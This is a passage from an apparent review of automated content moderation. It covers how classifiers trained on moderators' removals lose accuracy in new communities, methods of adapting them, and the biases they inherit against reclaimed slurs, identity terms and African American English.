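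The researchers drew the comments at random from "existing threads", which may explain the 98.3% better than either missed violations or strict reviewers. Chandrasekharan and Gilbert report that moderators make most removals within 24 hours, and a removed comment's text disappears from its thread. In a thread more than a day old, the worst comments would mostly be gone before sampling. Nearly all of the remaining comments would still be online later, however well or badly the moderators had done their job.

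The feed Crossmod checked may have been missing comments that moderators had removed. Only 1.7% of the comments it flagged had been removed, about the same rate as for comments picked at random. Kim and colleagues estimate that moderators remove about 5% of all comments, while Park and colleagues' totals, roughly 2.8 million removals against 253 million comments left up, suggest about 1%. Even a mediocre classifier trained on removals, as Crossmod was, should do much better than that on a feed that still contains the comments moderators went on to remove.

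The 98.3% is therefore weak evidence about how much moderators miss. The evidence that they miss many violations comes mainly from later work by Park and colleagues, who counted both removed and unremoved violations. Crossmod's result adds that experienced moderators, when shown some of the comments that had been left online, said most of them should be removed. They might not have removed them in practice. The violations that stayed online in Park and colleagues' 2016–17 sample had an average score of about 7 (seven more upvotes than downvotes), compared with about 10 for comments in general. Many users had evidently seen these comments and didn't mind them.

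### What four reviewers can establish

The average agreement of 95.3% is unlikely to reflect one unusually strict moderator. If the four moderators each reviewed the same number of flagged comments, even the most lenient must have agreed with at least 81% of the flags.

Four moderators can't show how moderators in general would respond. Having each person read more comments gives a better estimate of that person's standard, but the sample is still four people. If three in ten Reddit moderators were far more tolerant than these four, a random group of four would still include none of the tolerant ones about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). Moderators who volunteer to test a new tool also aren't a random group, because they probably worry more than most about what their current tools miss.

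The choice of subreddits also limits the result. The 100 communities in the removal dataset had an average of 5.76 million subscribers, and the smallest had 16,000. Both test communities had more than 10 million, and they may have been among those 100. The test doesn't show whether Crossmod would work in a new forum with a few hundred members and unusual rules, where a shared model would be most useful.

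### Use in a live community

Crossmod went into live use in a Reddit community of over 14 million members, according to an undated talk notice from Illinois CS, the computer science department that Chandrasekharan joined after his doctorate. The notice doesn't name the community. The developers do not appear to have published any results from this deployment, such as how many comments Crossmod flagged, how many of them moderators removed, or whether the team kept using it. A community of that size can also collect plenty of removals of its own, so success there wouldn't have shown that small communities benefit.

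Even so, live use could have resolved much of the uncertainty about the 95.3% figure. In a real queue, moderators see the thread and have to deal with the consequences of a removal. If they had still removed nine out of ten flagged comments, it would be hard to argue that the four reviewers had been unrealistically strict. The team could also have hidden a random half of the flags for a few days, during which moderators would have found some of those comments anyway through user reports or AutoModerator. The difference in removal rates between the two halves would have shown how many removals happened only because of Crossmod.

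## 2018–2023: Why accuracy falls in a new community, and methods of adaptation

The Crossmod test did not establish how much accuracy a classifier loses in a community unlike those it was trained on. Since 2018, other researchers have measured such losses, usually by training a detector of abusive language on one dataset and testing it on another. The losses were often severe. A theory from 2010 helps to explain them and identifies the part that more data from the source communities cannot reduce.

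### Different language and different judgement

A model trained in one community can fail in another because people there write differently. A classifier trained on r/politics has seen few of the insults that players of an online game use, even if moderators in both places would remove the same ones. In this situation, called covariate shift, the mix of comments differs between the communities, but moderators in both would make the same decision about any particular comment.

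Moderators in different communities may also decide differently about the same comment, which is called conditional shift. Ye, Sikka and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Content Moderation*, give the example of medical advice, which r/AskDocs allows and r/bodyweightfitness forbids. Unlabelled comments from the target community are easy to collect and can help with the first problem, but they help much less with conditional shift, because the text alone doesn't show which comments the moderators would remove.

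The share of comments that moderators remove also varies, from none to 21.7% among the 56 subreddits that Ye and colleagues studied. A threshold that suits one community can therefore flag far too many comments in another.

The causes of a fall in accuracy can be hard to tell apart. Yin and Zubiaga (2021), in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, describe code words, which are ordinary words such as "Skype" and "banana" that people give hateful meanings to evade filters. A classifier given only the words can't distinguish a community's objection to the ordinary topic from its objection to a second, hateful meaning.

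Classifiers also lose accuracy between datasets because the datasets cover different topics and define abuse differently. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, found that the harmless comments in a Wikipedia dataset were mostly about matters specific to that site. When they removed those topics from the training data, the classifier did better on other datasets and no worse on Wikipedia. Removing topics cannot fix the differences in definition, which they also studied.

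### An upper limit on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a borrowed classifier h can do. "Error" here means the share of comments on which the classifier and the moderators disagree. Leaving out a small allowance for estimating the divergence from a sample, the limit is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ

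The left side is the classifier's error in the target community, and ε_S(h) is its error in the source community.

The divergence d(S, T) measures how differently people write in the two communities. Two classifiers of the kind in use may disagree with each other more often in one community than in the other, and the divergence is twice the largest gap in disagreement rate that any pair can have. It is zero if both communities receive the same mix of comments.

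The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of errors in the two communities that any single classifier of this kind can achieve, and h* is the classifier that achieves it. λ is large if the moderators disagree with each other. It can also be large if classifiers of this kind are too simple, for example if they can't distinguish using a slur from quoting one.

The proof compares h with h*. In the target, the error of h is at most the error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement in the source by at most ½d. The rate in the source is in turn at most the sum of the errors of h and h* there. Combining these bounds gives the three terms.

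One can estimate the divergence, d, without any moderation decisions by training a second classifier to guess which community a comment came from. An error rate of 50% means the classifier cannot tell the communities apart, and lower rates mean they differ more, up to complete separation at zero. This gives only a rough, low estimate of d. Even so, in Ben-David and colleagues' experiments with Amazon reviews, accuracy tended to fall more when the estimated distance between two kinds of product was greater.

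λ is harder to estimate because it requires decisions from the target. Ben-David and colleagues could ignore it for reviews, since "a complete waste of my time" is negative whatever the product. In moderation, λ may be the largest term. The limit is also often too loose for its numerical value to be useful. For example, the estimated divergence between two hobby forums is large because their vocabularies differ, even though an insult may look much the same in both.

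### When communities reach opposite decisions

Suppose two communities receive identical comments but reach opposite decisions on 20% of them. A model that isn't told which community it is working for has to give each comment the same answer in both, so it will be wrong about each disputed comment in one of them. Even if it is right about all the other comments, its error rates in the two communities add up to 20%, an average of 10%.

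A model that reproduces the source's decisions perfectly has no error there and 20% error in the target. The divergence is zero, because the comments are identical, and λ is 20%, so the target error equals Ben-David and colleagues' limit. More source data would not reduce this error, because it would only help the model match the source more closely. Information about the target, such as some of its past decisions or, in later work with language models, its written rules, can remove the error by letting the model give different answers in the two communities.

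On a live site the disagreement would look smaller, because moderators remove few comments. Suppose each community removes 5% of comments and only half of those removals coincide. The communities then disagree about 5% of all comments, so a model that perfectly reproduces the source community's decisions is 95% accurate in the target community, but its precision and recall are both 50%.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

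Karan and Šnajder (2018), in *Cross-Domain Detection of Abusive Language Online*, reduced the labels in nine English datasets to abusive or not abusive. They then trained a simple classifier on the word counts of each dataset and tested each classifier on all nine. The table gives the F1 scores for four of the datasets. The last row gives the F1 score for flagging every comment, calculated from the share of abusive comments in each dataset.

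| Training data | Tested on newspaper comments | Tested on Fox News comments | Tested on tweets (racism and sexism) | Tested on Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper comments | **0.82** | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Fox News comments | 0.36 | **0.49** | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Tweets | 0.43 | 0.35 | **0.74** | 0.19 |
| Wikipedia comments | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.30 | **0.64** |
| None (flag everything) | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.18 |

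None of the twelve scores from transferred classifiers is meaningfully better than the score from flagging everything. A classifier trained on 143,614 Wikipedia comments scored 0.13 on the Fox News comments, while one trained on 1,069 Fox News comments scored 0.49. Karan and Šnajder concluded that a small dataset of the right kind is better than a very large one of another kind.

Part of the fall comes from differences in thresholds and definitions. In the newspaper data, a comment counted as abusive if even one annotator rated it above the lowest level of toxicity. By that rule 63% of the comments were abusive, compared with 10% in the Wikipedia data. A classifier trained on data with little abuse will flag very few newspaper comments, and an F1 of 0.05 suggests that this one did. A lower threshold for flagging comments might have recovered some of the loss.

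Neural networks also lost accuracy on new datasets. Most later studies report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for violations and acceptable comments. *Studying Generalisability across Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck, 2019) tested BERT across four datasets, and Yin and Zubiaga put the falls at 2 to 30 points. Older networks lost about 30 points. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) gives 20 to 40 points as the most common range of losses across studies.

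Some of these falls were measured from published scores that overstated how well the models performed on their home datasets. Yin and Zubiaga describe two leading models whose developers made mistakes in testing. One team extracted features from the training and test data together, and the other duplicated rare examples before splitting the data for testing.

Those scores come from older models, but newer ones have not solved the problem. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) found that larger language models transferred better. In Portuguese, however, *ToxSyn-PT* (2025) found that models trained on general social media abuse missed most hatred aimed at minorities, and that a model trained on hatred of minorities performed poorly on general abuse.

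In *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that changing datasets lowered performance far more than changing languages. They trained a multilingual version of BERT on English tweets, where it reached a macro-F1 of 0.795, and tested it on another dataset in English, French and Arabic. The drop on the English part is the effect of changing datasets, and any further drop in French or Arabic is the effect of changing languages.

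The dataset effect combines differences in wording, in the definition of "offensive" and in the share of offensive items. About a third of the training tweets were offensive, while only 12% of the items in the English part of the second dataset counted as inoffensive. The second dataset's annotators had also used labels such as "fearful", which Ren and colleagues counted as offensive.

### From English subreddits to other languages

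Ye and colleagues tested transfer on real moderation decisions. They collected 1.8 million comments over three weeks from 48 English-language subreddits, three German, three French and two Spanish, and checked a week later which ones moderators had removed.

The researchers first tested existing detectors of offensive language. The best of these, trained on tweets, had a macro-F1 of 81% on tweets and 79% on Reddit comments that annotators had labelled as offensive or not. When they compared its flags with moderators' removals instead of annotators' labels, its macro-F1 was 48%.

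Much of that last fall may come from the rarity of removals, which lowers F1 even for a good detector. A manual check gives better evidence that moderators were applying a different standard. Annotators read about 1,200 comments and found that 28% of the removed ones were offensive, as were 20% of those left up. Even a perfect detector of offensive language would therefore miss most removals. One removed comment directed a Minecraft player to someone on Instagram for help, and the detectors gave it an offensiveness score of 0.01.

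The researchers then trained two models, one multilingual and one English-only, on removals from the 48 English subreddits and tested both in all four languages. For the English-only model, software first translated the German, French and Spanish comments into English.

| Language of the test comments | Share removed | AUC, multilingual model | AUC, English model with translation |
|---|---|---|---|
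| English | 1.85% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| German | 0.86% | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| French | 0.23% | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Spanish | 0.66% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

With translation, the model ranked German and French comments slightly more accurately than English ones, but its English score was only 0.67, so exceeding it is weak evidence of successful transfer. The best offensive-language detector reached 0.61 on the same English comments without being trained on any removals. The English model was trained on comments from 48 communities with no information about which community each came from, so conflicting rules could have limited its accuracy even on English comments. Ye and colleagues also had no model trained on German or French removals for comparison, so the results don't show how much accuracy was lost in the transfer.

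Moderators could not have used the multilingual model as it stood, either. Its macro-F1 was 49.78% in German, 49.94% in French and 49.83% in Spanish. A program that never flagged anything would get exactly these scores at those removal rates, so the model must have flagged almost nothing. On test data with roughly equal numbers of removed and unremoved comments, its macro-F1 ranged from 57% to 64% across the three languages.

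### Pooling several sources

The simplest adaptation is to train one model on the decisions of several communities. The training data then contains more varied language, which should reduce errors due to covariate shift. Ben-David and colleagues showed that a mixture of sources can resemble the target more closely than any single source. But if the communities' decisions conflict, a pooled model learns a compromise between them.

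Ye and colleagues grouped subreddits on related subjects. With multilingual BERT, AUC rose from 0.62 for r/judaism alone to 0.68 for r/judaism and r/islam together, and stayed there when r/christianity was added. Adding r/lgbt to r/feminism raised AUC from 0.72 to 0.73, and adding r/racism did not raise it further. These results are weak evidence that grouping helps, because the test comments changed along with the group. The higher score for r/judaism and r/islam may only mean that comments in r/islam were easier to classify. A second model gave erratic results, and its AUC fell from 0.64 to 0.31 when r/anime was added to r/naruto.

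A larger test is more encouraging. *From Specialization to Generalization* (Edman, Dementieva and Fraser, 2026) fine-tuned one language model on 36 combined hate speech datasets, with about 650,000 examples, and compared it with copies of the same model, each fine-tuned on a single dataset. The pooled model did better on 14 of 17 tasks, with an average score of 70.3 against 68.0.

Unlike the model in the worked example, this one is given some information about the judgement it should make. Each prompt names the category, for instance by asking whether a text is hateful, so the model can answer differently when another dataset asks about offensive language. The 17 tasks came from datasets in the training pool, so the comparison shows the benefit of adding other data to a target's own. Edman and colleagues describe the improvement on datasets outside the pool as substantial, and this is the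 relevant result for a target with no data.

### Choosing similar sources on the Fediverse

A community can also choose to borrow only from similar communities. In *Toxicity in the Decentralized Web and the Potential for Model Sharing* (2022), Bin Zia, Raman and colleagues tested this on the Fediverse, a network of independently run social media servers that exchange posts. Each server's administrator decides what to allow. Many administrators are volunteers, and some run their servers on very cheap computers.

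The researchers studied 9.9 million posts from the 30 largest servers they found that used Pleroma, a program similar to Twitter. They didn't have the administrators' decisions, so they counted a post as toxic if Perspective, Google's automatic scorer of toxic comments, scored it above 0.5. This applied the same standard to every server, so the study is a fairly good test of what happens when only the language differs.

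A simple word-count model for each server reached an average macro-F1 of 0.84 on that server's own posts. The model from an adult-themed server scored 0.95 on its own server's posts but averaged 0.69 on other servers. About 93% of the adult-themed server's posts were about sex, compared with 1.4% on the other servers. The model that transferred best averaged 0.89 on other servers. It came from a server with nearly two million posts, including many copied from elsewhere, so its training data may have included some of the test posts.

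ModPair, the system they built, chooses sources in three steps:

1. Each server publishes a list of its words, with a weight for each. Words that are frequent on the server count for more, and words that appear in most posts count for less.
2. Each server compares its list with the others' and downloads the models of the three most similar servers. A model averages only 3.2 megabytes.
3. The three models vote on each new post, and the majority decides.

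On average, 83% of the models ModPair chose were among the three that would have worked best. Its macro-F1 averaged 0.89, higher than that of the servers' own models. This advantage matters most for a new server, whose own model would average only 0.52 after 500 labelled posts and 0.75 after 10,000. Comparing words requires no labels, unlike the weighting that Chandrasekharan and colleagues proposed.

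ModPair's weakness is that similar vocabulary doesn't imply similar judgement. Bin Zia and colleagues partly tested this by having each server accept every post on its most popular topic. ModPair's score fell by only 2.2%, because similar servers tended to accept the same topics. But ModPair could easily match a server for a politician's supporters with one for the politician's opponents. They also flipped up to a quarter of the labels at random, which lowered the score by 4.4%, but a consistent difference in policy, unlike random mistakes, doesn't partly cancel out in a vote.

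### Learning features common to both communities

Some methods try to make the model rely on signs of abuse that mean the same thing in both communities. Karan and Šnajder used an old technique that gives each word three weights: a general one, one for the source and one for the target. In the target, a word contributes

general weight + target weight

to a comment's score. An insult such as "moron" can get a high general weight, while a word that is abusive in only one place gets a high weight there. The technique needs some labelled comments from the target. The largest gain was on a set of racist and sexist tweets, where adding a dataset about aggression raised F1 from 0.68 to 0.73. On the newspaper comments, every added dataset made the classifier worse.

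Domain-adversarial training needs no labels from the target community. One part of a neural network turns each comment into a list of features, a second part uses these to predict which community the comment came from, and a third learns to predict the source community's moderation decisions. Training pushes the first part to produce features from which the second cannot identify the community. If this works, the divergence between the two communities' features falls to nearly zero.

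Making source and target data look alike can still leave a useless model, as *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) showed with a small example. Source items are numbers between −1 and 0, and those above −½ are violations. Target items lie between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ are violations. A single rule, "remove everything between −½ and 1½", is right for both. Adding 1 to every source item and subtracting 1 from every target item makes the two sets look identical, since both now fill the range from 0 to 1. But the violations are the upper half of the source set and the lower half of the target set. Any prediction that is right for one set is therefore wrong for the other, and the two error rates add up to 100%.

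Matching features between communities causes another problem when their removal rates differ. If the features look the same in both communities, the model flags the same share of comments in each. Suppose one community removes 2% of comments and the other removes 10%. Whatever share the model flags, its error rates in the two communities must add up to at least 8%. Zhao and colleagues proved a more general limit that also covers imperfect matching. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls such methods "fundamentally flawed" when the rates differ. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments on recognising handwritten and photographed digits, accuracy on the target dataset rose quickly, then declined as training continued.

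In *Transfer learning for abusive language detection*, Bose (2023) found that a simpler method improved accuracy across datasets and worked better than domain-adversarial training and other popular methods. The method continues the original training of a version of BERT on unlabelled comments from the target, hiding some of the words and having the model predict them. The model learns the target's vocabulary this way, but not which comments its moderators remove, because the training uses no moderation decisions.

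### Fine-tuning on a few target decisions

The target's own decisions are the most direct evidence of its standards. A community with a few hundred of them can fine-tune a borrowed model, or train on its own decisions and the source's together. Ben-David and colleagues studied the second option, in which training minimises

α × (error on target examples) + (1 − α) × (error on source examples)

With α = 0 the model learns only from the source, and with α = 1 only from the target. The best value depends on how much data each community has and how different the communities are. Target examples are more relevant, but a handful of them can be unrepresentative, so the source should have considerable weight when the target community is small.

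In theory, it is best to ignore the source completely once there are more than roughly d/A² target examples, because even unlimited source data would then do more harm than good. Here d is the complexity of the classifier and A is the total difference between the communities. With values close to those for the product reviews (d = 1,601 and A = 0.715), the threshold is about 3,130 examples. If the communities were half as different, it would be about 12,500. These figures come from a loose upper limit and a simple classifier, so they aren't a rule for moderators. They also count acceptable comments as well as violations, and 3,130 ordinary comments might include only 150 violations.

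Fine-tuning can make the model worse at its original task. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned their detector on 50, 200 or 500 examples from a new dataset. A few examples were enough to improve its accuracy on the new data, but its accuracy on the original tweets fell four to nine times as much as when they trained on both datasets together. Joint training lowered accuracy on the tweets by 3.2 to 4.1 points and raised it on the new data by 8.1 to 42.6. A subreddit with its own copy of a model can accept the loss because it doesn't need the model to work on the original data. A service that runs one model for many communities would need to keep old examples in the training data or maintain a separate version for each community.

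A fine-tuned model also goes out of date when moderators change the rules. During the summer when Ye and colleagues tracked the rules of the subreddits they studied, r/antiwork replaced "No politicians, no CEOs" with "No politicians, no employers, no landlords, no cops". A model trained on decisions from before the change would learn to accept landlords. However, fewer than 1% of rules changed in any week, and many of the edits only corrected punctuation or capital letters.

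## 2017–2026: Unequal errors and the bias inherited from moderators

Two models can have the same F1 even if one spreads its wrong flags evenly over all users and the other concentrates them on people who write in a particular dialect or mention that they are gay. A shared model can carry such a bias from its source communities into every community that adopts it. Most recent tests for this problem examine ready-made moderation systems, which learned from paid annotators or follow a written policy, so the tests are only indirect evidence about models trained on moderators' removals.

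### Reclaimed slurs and identity terms in recent systems

Some groups use slurs once aimed at them to express pride or friendship, which linguists call reclamation. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested how well eight AI systems recognise this. They used 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the b-word and an anti-gay slur they call the f-word. At least five members of the community targeted by the slur had judged each post, assuming that its author also belonged to that community. By majority vote, they classed about 59% of the posts as reclaimed uses and the rest as derogatory.

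Four of the systems were general-purpose language models, and four were built for moderation. Agreement with the majority vote, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, though its developers designed it mainly to screen conversations with chatbots. Labeling every post reclaimed would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system did better, and only when the prompt defined reclaimed and derogatory use.

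The researchers added a line to the policy for ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's F1 for recognising reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but labelling every post as reclaimed would have scored 0.74. The added line also made the model more lenient towards derogatory posts, so it had largely the same effect as raising the threshold for flagging posts.

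The systems did worst on the n-word, and Chance and Chang conclude that the errors disproportionately burden Black users. Another possible explanation is that the labels were unreliable. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected the labels from 21 annotators for *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* and found that members of the same community often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 again means chance-level agreement, was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word. The systems' results follow the same order, from worst on the n-word to best on the b-word. When annotators agree so little, the majority label is close to arbitrary, and no system can predict it well. The general-purpose models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not hold for the much stronger models of late 2026.

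Words that merely name a group cause similar errors, and here the right answer is clearer. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) tested hate speech detectors on text written by language models. It reports that, among the texts about gay people, Perspective flagged 87 hateful and 508 harmless ones, a precision of 15%. One of the harmless texts began "Gay people are awesome". All but one of the detectors had trouble with this group.

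*SLAyiNG* (2025), a collection of queer slang, contains only examples that its creators classed as harmless. A fastText classifier used to filter training data for language models labeled 7.8% of these examples toxic, and HateBERT, a version of BERT for detecting abusive language, labeled 31.2% toxic. Examples with reclaimed slurs got the highest toxicity scores, but other slang sometimes scored as high. The researchers suspect that the classifiers treat one common term of praise as an insult to women, which is its mainstream sense.

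### How a group's judgement gets into a model

A classifier trained on removals learns what a particular group of people objected to. In *Like trainer, like bot?*, Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017) tested how much it matters who those people are. They used 100,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, each rated for toxicity by ten crowd workers, and trained ten classifiers on men's ratings, ten on women's and ten on an equal mix. They then tested each classifier against ratings from men, from women and from both.

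| Trained on | Share of toxic comments found, by men's ratings | Share of toxic comments found, by women's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Men's ratings | 46% | 42% |
| Women's ratings | 47% | 43% |

Both kinds of classifier matched men's judgement better than women's. Binns and colleagues describe this as more false positives for women, but the rates in the table imply more missed comments. They found no such gap between men and women for acceptable comments. Changing who did the training shifted the results by only one percentage point. Women agreed with each other slightly less than men did, and fewer women rated each comment, so their average ratings may have been harder to predict.

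The experiment is therefore weak evidence that classifiers inherit a male or female standard, and the researchers, who used gender because it was easy to measure, did not set out to prove that they do. In moderation, a difference between two political camps or two sets of volunteers could matter much more. There is a clearer case of inherited bias on Reddit, where some of Kim and colleagues' classifiers learned from moderators' removals to flag any mention of moderators. Binns and colleagues warned that borrowing data for new communities could make such problems worse, because the raters' standards then come from outside those communities.

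Bias can also enter before a moderator sees a comment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two groups each post 1,000 comments, of which 50 break a rule. Users report 40 of the first group's violations and 20 of the second's, and moderators judge every report correctly, so they remove 4% of the first group's comments and 2% of the second's. A classifier trained on these decisions learns that the first group's way of writing doubles the chance of removal, even though both groups broke the rules equally often.

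Outsiders cannot easily tell how often this happens, because platforms rarely publish who reported what. In *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021) asked 909 American social media users whether a site had taken down their content or account in the past year for reasons they disagreed with.

| Respondents | Content taken down | Account taken down |
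|---|---|---|
| Transgender | 46% | 19% |
| Cisgender (not transgender or non-binary) | 26% | 10% |
| Conservative | 34% | 21% |
| Politically moderate | 25% | 10% |

Black respondents lost accounts more often than white respondents (16% versus 10%), but the difference in content removals was not statistically significant. The differences for transgender and conservative respondents remained after the researchers controlled for age, income, education and other characteristics.

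The reasons for removal differed between the groups. The researchers analysed written answers from 207 people who were transgender, Black or conservative. Of the transgender respondents, 21% described content, such as educational material about surgery, that a site had removed as "adult" although it seemed to follow the site's rules. Of the conservatives, 20% described removed posts that the researchers judged clearly false, often about Covid-19. Black respondents were more likely than the others to have had posts about racism or racial justice removed.

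A high removal rate can thus reflect mistaken removals, more rule-breaking or both, and a classifier given only the removals cannot tell these causes apart. The survey can't fully do so either. It relied on people's own accounts and left out removals they agreed with. The researchers, who state that they are all politically liberal, often had only a short description to judge by. Just 15 of the 200 people who had lost content named Reddit, and most believed the platform itself, not a volunteer moderator, had removed it.

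A classifier can learn to link a word too strongly with toxicity even if all the removals it was trained on were fair. Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths (2022), in *Enriching Abusive Language Detection with Community Context*, cite an analysis of Wikipedia comments in which annotators had labelled 58% of those containing "gay" as toxic, compared with 10% of all comments. A classifier that treats each word as an independent clue would multiply its estimate of the odds that a comment is toxic by about 12 if the comment contained "gay". This may do little harm where people mostly use the word as an insult, but in a support forum for gay people it would raise the toxicity scores of a large share of ordinary conversation.

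### African American English

African American English is a dialect common among Black Americans, though not all of them use it and some other people do. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two widely used sets of tweets that crowd workers had labelled for abuse. They identified the dialect with a statistical model that had learned which words are typical of tweets from neighbourhoods with different racial compositions. They then trained a neural network on each dataset and compared its errors across dialects.

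In the first dataset, the false positive rate for the label "offensive" was 46.3% on African American English tweets and 9.0% on tweets in white-aligned English. In the second, the rates for "abusive" were 26.0% and 4.5%. The opposite error was more common for white-aligned English. The first classifier labeled 7.9% of hateful or offensive tweets in white-aligned English as harmless, compared with 1.1% of those in African American English.

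The 46.3% is probably much higher than the rate on everyday tweets, because the first dataset came from a search for terms on a list of hate speech, and annotators labelled more than three quarters of the results offensive. On a separate collection of tweets from people who had stated their race, the same classifier gave Black users' tweets an average offensiveness probability of 20.0%, and white users' 13.5%. The average for Black users was still about one and a half times as high, and this comparison does not depend on guessing anyone's dialect.

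In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found the same pattern with five datasets and a simpler classifier. They drew samples from 1.1 million tweets by people who mostly used African American English and 14.5 million by people who mostly used white-aligned English. To see how much depended on vocabulary, they repeated the comparison using only tweets that contained the n-word spelled with a final "a", a form Black speakers often use in a friendly way. The table gives one label for each dataset.

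| Dataset and label | African American English, all tweets | White-aligned English, all tweets | Ratio | Ratio for tweets with the n-word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2017), offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Founta (2018), abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Waseem (2016), sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Waseem and Hovy (2016), sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Golbeck (2017), harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 | 1.1 |

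The gap shrinks when both groups use the same slur, so vocabulary matters, but one or two slurs can't account for most of the gap. The classifier trained on the first dataset labelled about 22% of the African American English tweets as offensive or hateful, compared with about 8% of the others. The n-word in this spelling and the b-word appear in at most 4% of the first group's tweets and under 1% of the second's. Even if the classifier flagged all of these tweets, they would explain only about a quarter of the 14-point gap. The rest must come from other swear words, harmless features of the dialect, or real differences in how often people are abusive.

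Davidson and colleagues could not separate these causes because nobody had labelled the tweets for abuse. They also note that the tool for identifying the dialect may rely on some of the same words as the abuse classifiers. Sap and colleagues had labels, but the annotators may have misread the dialect. The two studies still agree on the direction of the error, and Sap and colleagues' comparison by self-reported race supports this finding.

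### One threshold for two groups

If a model gives one group's comments higher scores, the obvious correction is to raise that group's threshold. In an invented example, groups A and B use the same site, but their members mostly talk within their own group. Each group posts 900 acceptable comments and 100 abusive ones. The model scores comments in A's dialect too high and is also worse at telling abuse from banter in that dialect.

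| Threshold | A's acceptable comments flagged | B's acceptable comments flagged | Abuse missed in A | Abuse missed in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for both | 180 (20%) | 45 (5%) | 15 | 25 |
| 0.7 for A, 0.5 for B | 45 (5%) | 45 (5%) | 40 | 25 |
| 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B | 180 (20%) | 180 (20%) | 15 | 8 |

With one threshold for both, A's members are four times as likely as B's to have an acceptable comment flagged. Raising A's threshold to 0.7 removes that difference, but A's members then read 40 abusive comments instead of 15. Lowering B's threshold also equalizes the false positive rates, but it does so by raising B's rate to match A's. Neither change equalizes both false positives and missed abuse, which would take a model that is more accurate on A's dialect.

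Separate thresholds also require identifying each user's group. Reddit doesn't record its users' race, so the software would have to infer it from their writing, and anyone could imitate the dialect to get the more lenient threshold. If the two groups talked to each other, some of the extra abuse would reach B instead.

Defenders of stricter moderation argue that missed abuse also affects some groups more than others. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI. All five missed too much implicit hate, which relies on stereotypes or irony instead of slurs, especially when it targeted LGBTQIA+ people. They also flagged too many reclaimed slurs and too much harmless content about the same people. A higher threshold for flagging would reduce these errors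 but let through more implicit hate.

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) cites earlier tests in which BERT classifiers misclassified abuse of women about twice as often as abuse of other protected groups. Models trained on Reddit removals may well have the same weakness, because in Park and colleagues' 2016–17 sample, moderators left up most of the comments with misogynistic or vulgar slurs.

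### Fairness to speakers and fairness to communities

A shared model can be unfair to a group of speakers within a community, or to a whole community compared with others. Suppose the model from the example, with its single threshold of 0.5, serves two forums. Group A writes 10% of the acceptable comments in the first forum and 90% in the second, so the false positive rate is 6.5% in the first and 18.5% in the second.

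The second forum's moderators will soon notice that the model works badly for them, and they can raise the threshold without knowing anyone's identity. In the first forum, the average looks fine, but the model still flags 20% of the acceptable comments by A's members. Comparing communities would not reveal this, although the accuracy of later shared models also varies between communities. The same question arises about groups that aren't demographic, such as Wikipedia editors without an account.

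The two kinds of fairness can also conflict. A model that perfectly reproduces each moderation team's decisions serves all communities equally well, but if one team is harsher on African American English, the model will be too. Correcting this means overruling that community's moderators, which is much easier to justify when they misread a dialect than when a support group deliberately bans arguments that a debating forum welcomes. Binns and colleagues argue that no classifier can be "neutral" and that some communities legitimately want stricter or looser limits than others. If every community used the same model, such differences could disappear. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) cites a warning about this "algorithmic monoculture", in which the outlook built into one dominant language model shapes moderation worldwide.

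### Better data and separate tests

Developers can rebalance the training data, for example by adding harmless comments that contain "gay" or are written in African American English. This should weaken false associations between words and removal. Davidson and colleagues trace part of the bias to researchers collecting the tweets by searching for terms from a hate speech list, which brought in a disproportionate number in African American English.

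One objection to collecting more comments is that they do not help if the labels are wrong. Feminist and anti-racist activists had labelled one of Davidson and colleagues' five datasets, but the classifier trained on it still called African American English tweets sexist almost twice as often as the other tweets. Better instructions may help more. Sap and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate 1,351 tweets, telling some of them which dialect a tweet was in and asking others to consider the author's likely race. Workers given neither instruction said that 42.5% of the African American English tweets could offend someone, compared with 33.1% for those told the dialect and 30.1% for those asked to consider race.

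The lower figures are not necessarily more accurate. Three quarters of the workers who gave their race were white, and some may have softened their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. Researchers also can't repeat the exercise with old removals, because the moderators made those decisions years ago. They would have to pay new annotators, whose standards might differ from the community's.

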